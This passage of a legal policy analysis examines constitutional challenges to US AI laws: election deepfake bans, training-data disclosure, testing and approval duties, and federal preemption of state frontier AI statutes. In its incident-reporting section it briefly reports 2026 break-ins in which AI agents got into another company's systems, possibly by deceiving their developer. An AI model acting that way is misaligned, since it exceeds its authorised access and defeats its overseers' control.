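X also sued over Minnesota's ban, with less success. Judge Laura Provinzino paused X's constitutional claims during Kohls's appeal, according to Internet Cases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). On 2 December 2025 she ruled that X lacked standing to bring its Section 230 claim, FindLaw reports, because it hadn't shown that it ever distributes deepfakes with the intent to influence an election (MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*). Minnesota has since asked her to dismiss X's amended complaint, arguing that the company still faces no credible threat of prosecution (Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*).

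The two cases suggest that a state should require knowledge and intent if it wants to avoid a legal fight with platforms. However, such a law rarely makes a platform do anything.

Section 230 is much less of an obstacle to Congress, which can amend it. A federal removal rule would still have to satisfy the First Amendment. The TAKE IT DOWN Act's 48-hour rule covers sexual images, in which the public has little legitimate interest. The same rule for political videos would push platforms to delete lawful satire, because taking longer to check a video would risk a penalty.

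An AI developer can't rely on Section 230 as easily as a social network can. The statute protects a service from liability for content that someone else created, and a company whose model generates a video arguably helped create it.

### Election rules with better prospects

A ban on false voting information is much more likely to survive than a general deepfake ban. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court wrote that it did "not doubt" that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. The case was about political clothing at polling places, so the remark doesn't bind lower courts, but few would ignore it. The ban is also consistent with *Alvarez*, because a court can check a polling date against an official record, the harm is a lost vote, and a correction may come too late.

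The FAIR Elections Act adds further protection against a challenge by requiring that the speaker know the statement is false and intend to stop someone from voting. But it covers only lies made with AI, and courts treat gaps like this as a sign that a law isn't serving its stated purpose. Covering all such lies, however they are made, would close the gap. The act's ban on fakes of election officials is more vulnerable to a challenge when the only harmful intent is to harass, because harsh mockery of an official can look like harassment.

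The AI Ads Act also looks safe. It covers fraudulent claims to act for a campaign, and the *Alvarez* justices cited laws against impersonating officials as an example of laws that remained valid.

Labels on political ads fall in between. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Court voted 8–1 to uphold a rule that certain political ads name their sponsor on screen for four seconds, even though some of the ads lasted only ten. The AI Transparency in Elections Act would require a spoken statement of the same length. But the rule in *Citizens United* disclosed who paid for an ad, and a notice about software gives voters much less information. If the AI notice were added to the existing sponsor statement, a ten-second ad could lose eight seconds.

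The act would also require a label on harmless uses, such as the restored voice of Bobby Rush. Limiting the requirement to ads that falsely show a real person saying or doing something would make the burden easier for the government to justify. A short label would also be easier to defend. The Ninth Circuit blocked San Francisco's health warnings on soda ads in 2019 because they had to fill 20% of the ad, and a political advertiser has a stronger claim to its ad space than a soda company.

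Rules on the companies that build AI tools have a shorter record in court. Minnesota legislators voted by a combined 197 to 1 to ban these companies from letting users create fake nude images of identifiable people. xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the ban took effect. The trial judge refused to block it, partly because he thought xAI had waited too long, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). But the Eighth Circuit put the ban on hold on 2 October, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

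The injunction lasts only while the case continues, so it doesn't settle whether the ban is constitutional. But it is a bad sign for a rule that would make image generators refuse to depict candidates. Unlike a ban on fake nudes, which have little political value, that rule would block cartoons, parody and the candidates' own ads. A duty to mark output as AI-generated is much easier to defend, because the mark states a plain fact about how the company's product made the file. Hidden marks are safer than visible ones, which put words on a picture that a user may have made as art or protest.

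### Training-data disclosure

xAI sued California in December 2025, days before AB 2013 took effect. In its motion for an injunction, xAI made three claims:

- **Speech:** the law forces the company to speak about how it builds its Grok models.
- **Takings:** the law makes it reveal trade secrets without payment.
- **Vagueness:** the law doesn't make clear what a developer has to publish, which violates due process.

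Only the vagueness claim attacks the law as a whole. The other two concern its effect on xAI.

On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. He treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, applied intermediate scrutiny and found that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026). On the takings claim, he found that xAI hadn't identified its trade secrets specifically enough (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026). *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that he faulted the company for arguing in generalities and hypotheticals.

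xAI appealed, and Bernal paused the rest of the case. The Ninth Circuit heard arguments on 18 November and had published no decision by 28 November, so the law remains in force. xAI argues that even a partial list of its sources would show rivals what data to collect. California replies that the summaries are factual product information and that xAI hasn't named a secret it would have to publish. xAI's own summary lists only broad groups of sources, which makes its takings claim harder to believe. But Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information would end, and the law's open-ended list of topics makes that a fair question.

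The Knight First Amendment Institute, which often argues against speech restrictions, supports California here. It argues in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that courts should review laws like this leniently because accurate product information helps people choose products and understand their effects.

Two Ninth Circuit decisions will probably matter most. In one, *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the court blocked part of a California law, AB 587, that required social media companies to report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and misinformation. California called this simple transparency, but Judge Smith wrote that the question was "transparency into what?" Smith reasoned that a company that defines misinformation is taking a position on a political dispute, so its report isn't commercial speech and strict scrutiny applies. Smith added that the report doesn't become commercial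 because some customers would find it useful, any more than the political affiliations of a company's managers would.

On 9 November 2026 the court drew a similar line in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a case about climate disclosures. California can probably make large companies report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but probably can't make them report emissions by suppliers and customers or publish assessments of their climate-related financial risk. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court treated reports on a company's own emissions as commercial speech because they give investors facts about its operations. The court therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, and it credited studies showing that such reports had cut emissions by 7% to 8%. The decision was split and preliminary, and WilmerHale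 expected further appeals.

AB 2013 looks more like the emissions reports than the content reports. It requires facts about a company's own operations, such as when it collected its data and whether it bought any. The law is weakest on evidence that this information is useful. OpenAI and Anthropic complied without naming a dataset, so xAI can argue that the summaries do little for consumers. California could demand more detail to make them useful, but that would strengthen the trade-secret argument. AB 2013 will probably survive, but its position is weaker than the March ruling suggests.

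### How far this carries over to the federal bills

H.R. 8094 requires a basic summary of sources much like AB 2013's, so a ruling for California would help defend that requirement. The bill goes further by requiring companies to disclose how a model handles risky questions, including those about elections. The FTC could ask for the share of such questions a model refused, which is a fact, but asking the company to define election misinformation would conflict with *X Corp. v. Bonta*. Because the FTC would write the details, Congress could avoid this conflict by limiting the duty to test results and existing policies.

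The CLEAR Act would impose a heavier burden, because a list of works takes far more effort to compile than a summary. But its purpose is clearer, and protecting copyright is a stronger interest than satisfying general consumer curiosity. The Constitution gives Congress power over copyright, and an author who finds her book on the list can offer a license or sue. The list is less certain to count as commercial speech, because it informs copyright owners instead of customers, although licensing a work is also a commercial transaction.

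In *Sanchez*, the Ninth Circuit rejected a requirement to report suppliers' emissions, partly because companies would have to rely on other people's data or on estimates. The CLEAR Act raises a similar problem because it covers anyone who releases a model as well as anyone who trains one, so a small company might have to list the works another company used for training. Congress could let the small company link to the original developer's notice, as H.R. 8094 does, and excuse omissions made in good faith.

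The TRAIN Act is less vulnerable to a free-speech challenge because a developer would give records privately to one copyright owner. Unusually, a court clerk would issue the subpoena for those records before any lawsuit exists. Internet providers argued in the early 2000s that a similar copyright process exceeded the courts' constitutional role, but an appeals court decided that case on other grounds. Letting a judge review disputed subpoenas would help the Act survive a similar challenge.

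Takings claims threaten all of these bills less than they seem. A developer would have to identify a real secret, such as an unusual data source that gives its model an advantage. Its claim would be strongest for models it built before the law passed, because it had no warning that it would have to disclose the data. The CLEAR Act covers older models, so developers could make this argument against it. For models built after the law passed, the government could argue, as in *Monsanto*, that the developer knew the terms.

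The company could answer with *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit that justified taking some of them. Lawyers would then argue over whether permission to sell a chatbot is a special benefit, as it is for pesticides. Even if the company had a valid claim, it could normally sue the federal government for compensation, so a court would be unlikely to block the whole law.

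Letting developers redact trade secrets would remove most of the risk. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, points to SB 53, California's law on frontier models, which allows such redactions. AB 2013 has no such provision.

### A duty to test and a duty to publish

Requiring a company to red-team its model is much like requiring a carmaker to crash-test its cars, because the company has to do something but doesn't have to say anything to the public. A developer could object that a model is expressive, so a costly test burdens speech as a compulsory legal review would burden a publisher. Courts would probably reject this argument if the test covers hacking or weapons and not the opinions expressed in the model's output.

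The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, which raises a separate issue under the Fourth Amendment's limits on government searches. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let police inspect hotel registers on demand, because hotel owners could be punished for refusing before they had a chance to take their objections to a neutral official. Courts allow surprise inspections in a few dangerous industries, such as mining, but AI companies don't yet have mining's long history of regulation. Congress could lower the risk by giving a company a quick hearing before penalizing it for refusing access.

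Publishing test results brings compelled speech back in. Suppose Larkfield, the invented company, had to publish these statements:

1. In 200 attempts, the model gave useful help with a pathogen six times.
2. The model has less than a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe next year.
3. The model's benefits justify its risks.

The first statement, like a report of a factory's emissions, describes something that happened in Larkfield's own laboratory, and a court would probably allow the government to require it under intermediate scrutiny. The second is a prediction, and the third is a value judgment. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the climate-risk reports failed because they required predictions about uncertain events and judgments about how a company should respond to climate change.

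The July FRONTIER Act combines all of these. A developer would have to publish its test results and explain how it sets its risk thresholds and decides whether to release a model. The government could distinguish *X Corp. v. Bonta* by pointing out that people disagree about what counts as misinformation, while almost nobody disputes that an epidemic caused by a homemade pathogen would be a disaster. That argument is good for biological weapons but weaker for loss of control, since experts still disagree about how likely that is and even how to measure it.

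Congress could limit the required public reports to what the company tested, how, and what it found, and have the company send its predictions to the Commerce Department in confidence. Confidentiality wouldn't fully remove the objection, because AB 587's reports also went to a state official. But a regulator that needs a forecast to prevent a disaster has a much stronger interest than a state that wants to inform social media users.

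The act would also make the biggest developers publish a summary and a redacted copy of their outside assessor's report. In 1986 the Supreme Court ruled that California couldn't make a utility, Pacific Gas & Electric, send customers a newsletter written by its critics. A developer could argue that being forced to publish an assessor's criticism is similar. Congress could easily fix this by having the Commerce Department publish the report itself, so that developers wouldn't have to publish someone else's views.

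### Approval before release

An approval rule is a prior restraint if a model is speech, and ordinary product regulation if it isn't. There are good arguments on both sides of whether a model is speech.

Developers can point out that federal appeals courts have treated computer code as speech, and that the Supreme Court has given video games First Amendment protection. A company also makes editorial choices when it trains a model to be cautious, funny or neutral about politics. Users have a First Amendment right to receive information, which doesn't depend on whether a machine can have rights. On this view, requiring a license for a chatbot would be unconstitutional, just as it would be for an encyclopedia.

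The government can answer that a model, unlike an encyclopedia, can break into a hospital's computers. People can read code, but they can learn almost nothing from reading the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights. No employee chooses or even sees most of a model's answers. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's death, declined at an early stage to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. Even where courts have protected code, they have let the government regulate what it does. In 2001 an appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs, applying intermediate scrutiny because the order targeted the program's function.

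The answer may therefore depend on how the model could cause harm. If officials block a model because it can hack a power station by itself, they are regulating what it does. But when the concern is that it can explain how to make a pathogen, the harm comes from information that a person reads and uses. A court might apply strict scrutiny in that case, though the government could still win. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court applied a demanding test and upheld a ban on giving expert advice to foreign terrorist groups, even about peaceful activities. In 1979 a federal judge stopped a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, though the government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information.

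A constitutionally safe approval law would have narrow written standards, a short deadline, a requirement that the government justify any refusal, and prompt review by a judge. These protections come from *Freedman* and later cases about permits for speech. Anthropic's draft bill comes closest, because the government would have to win in court before it could block a model. The July FRONTIER Act puts the burden of proof on the government but postpones most court review until an emergency order is final. MONITOR would be riskier if it barred developers from releasing a model until officials approved it.

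The SAFE AI Act's limits on internal use are easier to defend against a First Amendment challenge than its limits on release. When only Larkfield's engineers can use a model, its output isn't directed at the public, so a rule about what the model may do inside the company looks more like a laboratory safety rule than a restriction on speech.

The bigger risk with any approval law is a loose standard. If the secretary of commerce can refuse to approve a model for being "unacceptably dangerous", a developer can argue that the phrase would also cover a model whose political answers the secretary dislikes. Defining the danger by measured abilities, such as completing a specified cyberattack without help, would make that abuse harder and the law easier to defend.

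### The rules ranked by legal risk

The table ranks the rules from most to least likely to survive a constitutional challenge. The rankings are estimates, and the pending decision in xAI's appeal could move the disclosure rules up or down.

| Rule | Legal risk | Main reason | How drafting could lower the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to test a model | Low | It mostly regulates conduct | Give companies a hearing before penalizing them for refusing inspectors |
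| Ban on fraudulently claiming to act for a campaign | Low | Fraud and impersonation laws survived *Alvarez* | Keep the requirement of fraud |
| Ban on false voting information | Low | The facts are checkable and the harm is specific | Cover lies made without AI |
| TRAIN Act records on request | Low to moderate | The records are private, but the subpoena comes before a lawsuit | Let a judge review disputed requests |
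| Duty to mark AI output | Low to moderate | The mark is a fact about the product | Prefer hidden marks, and keep visible labels small |
| General training-data summary | Low to moderate | It covers facts about the company's own operations | Allow redactions, and define the required items |
| Duty to publish test results | Low for results, moderate for forecasts | Forecasts resemble the climate-risk reports that failed | Publish facts, and file predictions confidentially |
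| CLEAR Act list of works | Moderate | It is burdensome and may require other companies' data | Allow links to earlier notices, and excuse honest gaps |
| AI labels on all political ads | Moderate | They take up political speech and cover harmless uses | Limit them to false depictions of real people |
| Approval before release | Moderate to high | It may be a prior restraint | Define dangerous abilities, set deadlines and guarantee quick court review |
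| Ban on deceptive deepfakes of candidates | High | It restricts political speech because of its content | Require proof of knowing deception and real harm |
| Duty on platforms to remove political deepfakes | Very high | It encourages platforms to delete lawful speech, and Section 230 blocks state versions | Require removal only after a court finds the video unlawful |

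## Should federal rules replace state ones?

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws that require frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and most states have passed a law on election deepfakes. If Congress writes its own rules, it will have to decide which of these state laws stay in force.

### Floors and ceilings

Federal law is supreme over state law, so Congress can displace state rules on any subject within its powers. It can set a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. The federal minimum wage is a floor, and many states require employers to pay more. The federal rules on nutrition labels are a ceiling, so a state can't require packaged food to carry a different label.

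Suppose Congress gave developers 15 days to report a serious incident and New York gave them 72 hours. Developers would still have to report to New York within 72 hours if the federal rule were a floor, but New York's deadline would no longer apply if it were a ceiling.

### What three states require of frontier developers

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York enacted the RAISE Act that December, effective 1 January 2027. Illinois enacted SB 315 in 2026. All three laws use a training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations and put most duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The table draws on comparisons by the Future of Privacy Forum and CSIS.

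| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | The developer assesses its own models | The developer assesses its own models | The developer assesses its own models |
| Outside checks | Optional, but it must disclose whether it used any | Optional, but it must disclose whether it used any | Compulsory independent audit |
| Publication | Safety framework, and a report with each new model | Safety framework, and a report with each new model | Safety framework, and a report with each new model |
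| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |

Developers choose most of the tests themselves, as they would under the July FRONTIER Act. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and none of the three laws includes this requirement.

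### SB 53's first year

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so there is little evidence yet about whether it makes models safer. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes the law mainly as a way to gather evidence. Companies design and disclose their own precautions, and officials check their claims. The law's clearest result so far is that New York and Illinois copied its approach.

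According to the same report, California still has to increase the supply of people who can evaluate models, make sure it learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

The 2026 break-ins showed two weaknesses in incident reporting rules. California's SB 53 was in force when OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems. But according to the Future of Privacy Forum, state laws generally define a reportable incident as one that causes harm, such as death, injury or property loss. OpenAI may therefore not have had to report the break-in to California, unless the agents' behavior counted as deceiving their developer. The July FRONTIER Act would make any loss of control reportable. Reporting can also come late if the deadline starts only when a company discovers an incident, because the incident can go unnoticed in the company's logs, as Anthropic's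 did for about three months.

Some conservatives also support this kind of law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that usually favors light regulation, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

### State election deepfake laws

By 15 June 2026, 33 states had enacted at least one law on election deepfakes, according to the entries in Public Citizen's *Tracker*. Massachusetts let its law expire and a court struck down Hawaii's, which leaves 31. The total had grown from five states at the end of 2023 to 21 a year later and 28 at the end of 2025.

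Most of these laws require a label on deceptive AI media about a candidate, often only in the weeks or months before a vote. A few states, including Minnesota and Texas, ban such media close to an election. California also tried to make platforms remove it, but lost in court. Public Citizen, which campaigns for these laws, reports that all of them passed with bipartisan support.

### Overriding state laws without a statute

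Congress came close in 2025 to stopping states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. A budget bill included the ban, but the Senate voted 99–1 on 1 July to remove it.

Trump then tried to act without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. It also denied states with "onerous" AI laws some of their federal broadband money.

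A president can't repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. The second argument is hard to make against SB 53 while Congress has no frontier AI statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a similar dispute. In July the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly override laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict, and the privacy group EPIC replied that the agency has no authority to displace state law.

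Lawsuits can influence state law even without a ruling. Colorado's 2024 act regulated AI used in important decisions, such as hiring and lending. xAI and the Justice Department both sued, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a weaker replacement that relies on notices to consumers. EPIC complained that the new version drops many safety and testing requirements. Colorado had been reconsidering the act anyway, so the suits may not have been decisive.

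### The June draft

The Great American AI Act, the June discussion draft, would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still have regulated how people use AI.

According to Roll Call, an accompanying document from Trahan's office said the draft would displace California's training-data law (AB 2013) and part of its marking law (SB 942). The document also said the three frontier laws would be "federalized", a word the draft gives no separate meaning. The law firm DLA Piper's analysis, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), concluded that the draft could preempt all three.

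The line between development and use is also hard to draw. A state could probably require a company to tell users that its chatbot isn't human. If the state required the company to train the chatbot differently, a court might treat that as regulating development.

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption clause was broad enough to make it harmful overall. The draft's incident-reporting rule supports his view, because it would have replaced the 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois with a 15-day deadline for most incidents.

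### The July clause

The July FRONTIER Act has a narrower clause with no expiry date. Under section 9(b), no state could "adopt or enforce" a rule that imposes "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers with respect to any Covered Subject Area". The U.S. House of Representatives text lists three such areas:

- disclosure of how a developer manages catastrophic risks, including its red-teaming results;
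- audits and other outside assessments related to those risks;
- reports to government about safety incidents.

A section-by-section summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets. But the word "new" in the clause is ambiguous. If it means duties that a state creates after the federal act passes, the three laws would remain in force. The summary and the word "enforce" suggest that the sponsors meant any duty beyond the federal ones.

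AB 2013 would probably survive, because the summaries it requires aren't about catastrophic risk. State deepfake laws, which mostly regulate the people who make and spread fakes, probably would too. The clause also preserves rules protecting children, laws that don't single out AI developers, and states' control over their own AI purchases. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, these changes won over Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had objected to the June version.

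A state could apparently still require a developer to red-team its own models. But it couldn't require the developer to disclose the results or to let an outsider check them, so it would have trouble enforcing the requirement.

The preemption clause protects anyone who builds an AI model, but the federal duties apply only to models built with more than 10^26 operations. If a company built a dangerous model with half that much computing power, the act would require nothing of it, and a state couldn't make it publish a risk assessment.

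The bill could also leave a gap of up to a year between state and federal rules. Its preemption clause has no delayed start, but large developers would have a year to publish their federal safety frameworks. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, California could lose its power to enforce SB 53's framework rule that day, and the federal version might not apply until January 2028. Congress could prevent this by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement begins.

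### From ceiling to floor

On 19 November Trahan published a summary of her revised bill, which replaces this clause with "floor preemption". The federal act would override only state laws that are less protective. The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act don't override stronger state laws either, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Anthropic has also promised to rewrite the part of its draft bill that overrides state laws.

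If federal rules set a floor, someone must decide which law is more protective. SB 53 allows more time for incident reports than the July bill does, but it also requires companies to give employees a way to raise concerns anonymously. A judge might struggle to say which is stronger as a whole. Comparing them duty by duty would be easier, and developers would then follow the federal deadline and California's rule on employees. Congress should specify a duty-by-duty comparison in the text.

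### The case for one national rule

The tech industry's main argument is cost. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports CCIA's estimate that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue, based on CCIA's assumption that businesses would adopt AI faster.

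That figure is of little use for judging frontier safety laws. It depends on CCIA's own assumptions and covers state AI laws in general, of which CCIA counted 131 enacted in 2025 alone. A hospital won't decide against buying an AI scheduling tool because the developer has to report incidents to Illinois. The three frontier laws are also so similar that a developer can mostly comply with all of them by following the strictest, and the extra work is mainly a few more filings.

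Consistency would matter much more if states began to require approval before release. Suppose ten states each reviewed new models and the slowest took 90 days. Companies can't easily release an online model in only 40 states, so the slowest state would set the release date for the whole country. Even now, a safety framework written for California covers a model that people use in Ohio, whose voters had no say in California's law. Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an essay by Obernolte and Trahan, argues that Congress should build the national framework itself.

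The federal government also has knowledge that states lack. A state official without a security clearance can't see the NSA's hacking benchmark or learn what foreign governments are trying to build. This is a strong reason to leave weapons testing to federal agencies. But a state doesn't need secret knowledge to require a company to publish its safety plan, so the federal advantage is a weak reason to stop it from doing so.

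### The case for state rules

States have acted faster than Congress. Three enacted frontier AI laws before either chamber had passed a frontier bill, and if a federal statute passed, its main duties would not take effect for a year or more.

States have also tried different rules, and Congress can learn from them. Legislators in California and New York considered requiring outside evaluation but dropped it, while Illinois made audits mandatory. Virginia ordered a study of licensed private assessors, like the IVOs in the FRONTIER Act. In a few years Congress could compare the incident records of audited and unaudited developers. That comparison may be less informative because the same few companies operate in every state, so an audit in Illinois will probably change how they behave everywhere. CSIS argues that such experiments should inform a federal law instead of being treated as an obstacle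 to one.

State laws also protect people if Congress sets a weak standard. Under SB 53, a developer that earns $600 million a year and has spent $900 million on AI over the past three years would have to publish a safety framework if it trained a model above the compute threshold. The July FRONTIER Act wouldn't require one, because the developer has spent less than $1 billion, and the act's preemption clause would stop California from requiring one. Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group ARI, made this objection to the June draft, arguing in a statement quoted by Roll Call that it would turn a minimum standard into a maximum.

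The states currently have the better argument on publication and incident reports, because duplicate requirements add little work and the federal replacements have been weaker in some respects. That could change if states' requirements began to conflict.

### Different answers for different requirements

Testing for national security risks is the best candidate for a single national rule, particularly if the government can block a release. Defense is a federal responsibility, the most useful information is classified, and conflicting state decisions could keep a model off the market indefinitely. States could still require publication and run their own incident reporting.

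Copyright is mostly federal too. The Copyright Act stops states from creating rights equivalent to copyright, and authors must sue for infringement in federal court, so a national list of works, like the one in the CLEAR Act, makes more sense than 50 state lists. AB 2013 can exist alongside a federal list because it creates no right equivalent to copyright and requires only a general summary for the public. If Congress displaced AB 2013 before passing a disclosure rule, as the June draft would have done, authors and consumers would have less information than they have now.

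States have the strongest claim to keep their own rules when those rules cover elections. The Constitution lets states run congressional elections unless Congress overrides them, and Congress has much less power over races for governor or mayor. Federal campaign law already displaces some state rules for federal races, though courts have read that provision narrowly. The proposed federal deepfake ban, H.R. 5272, protects only federal candidates. It wouldn't have covered the 2026 ad in Maine made entirely of deepfakes of a candidate for governor. Replacing state laws with a federal law of the same scope would therefore leave candidates for state office with less protection.
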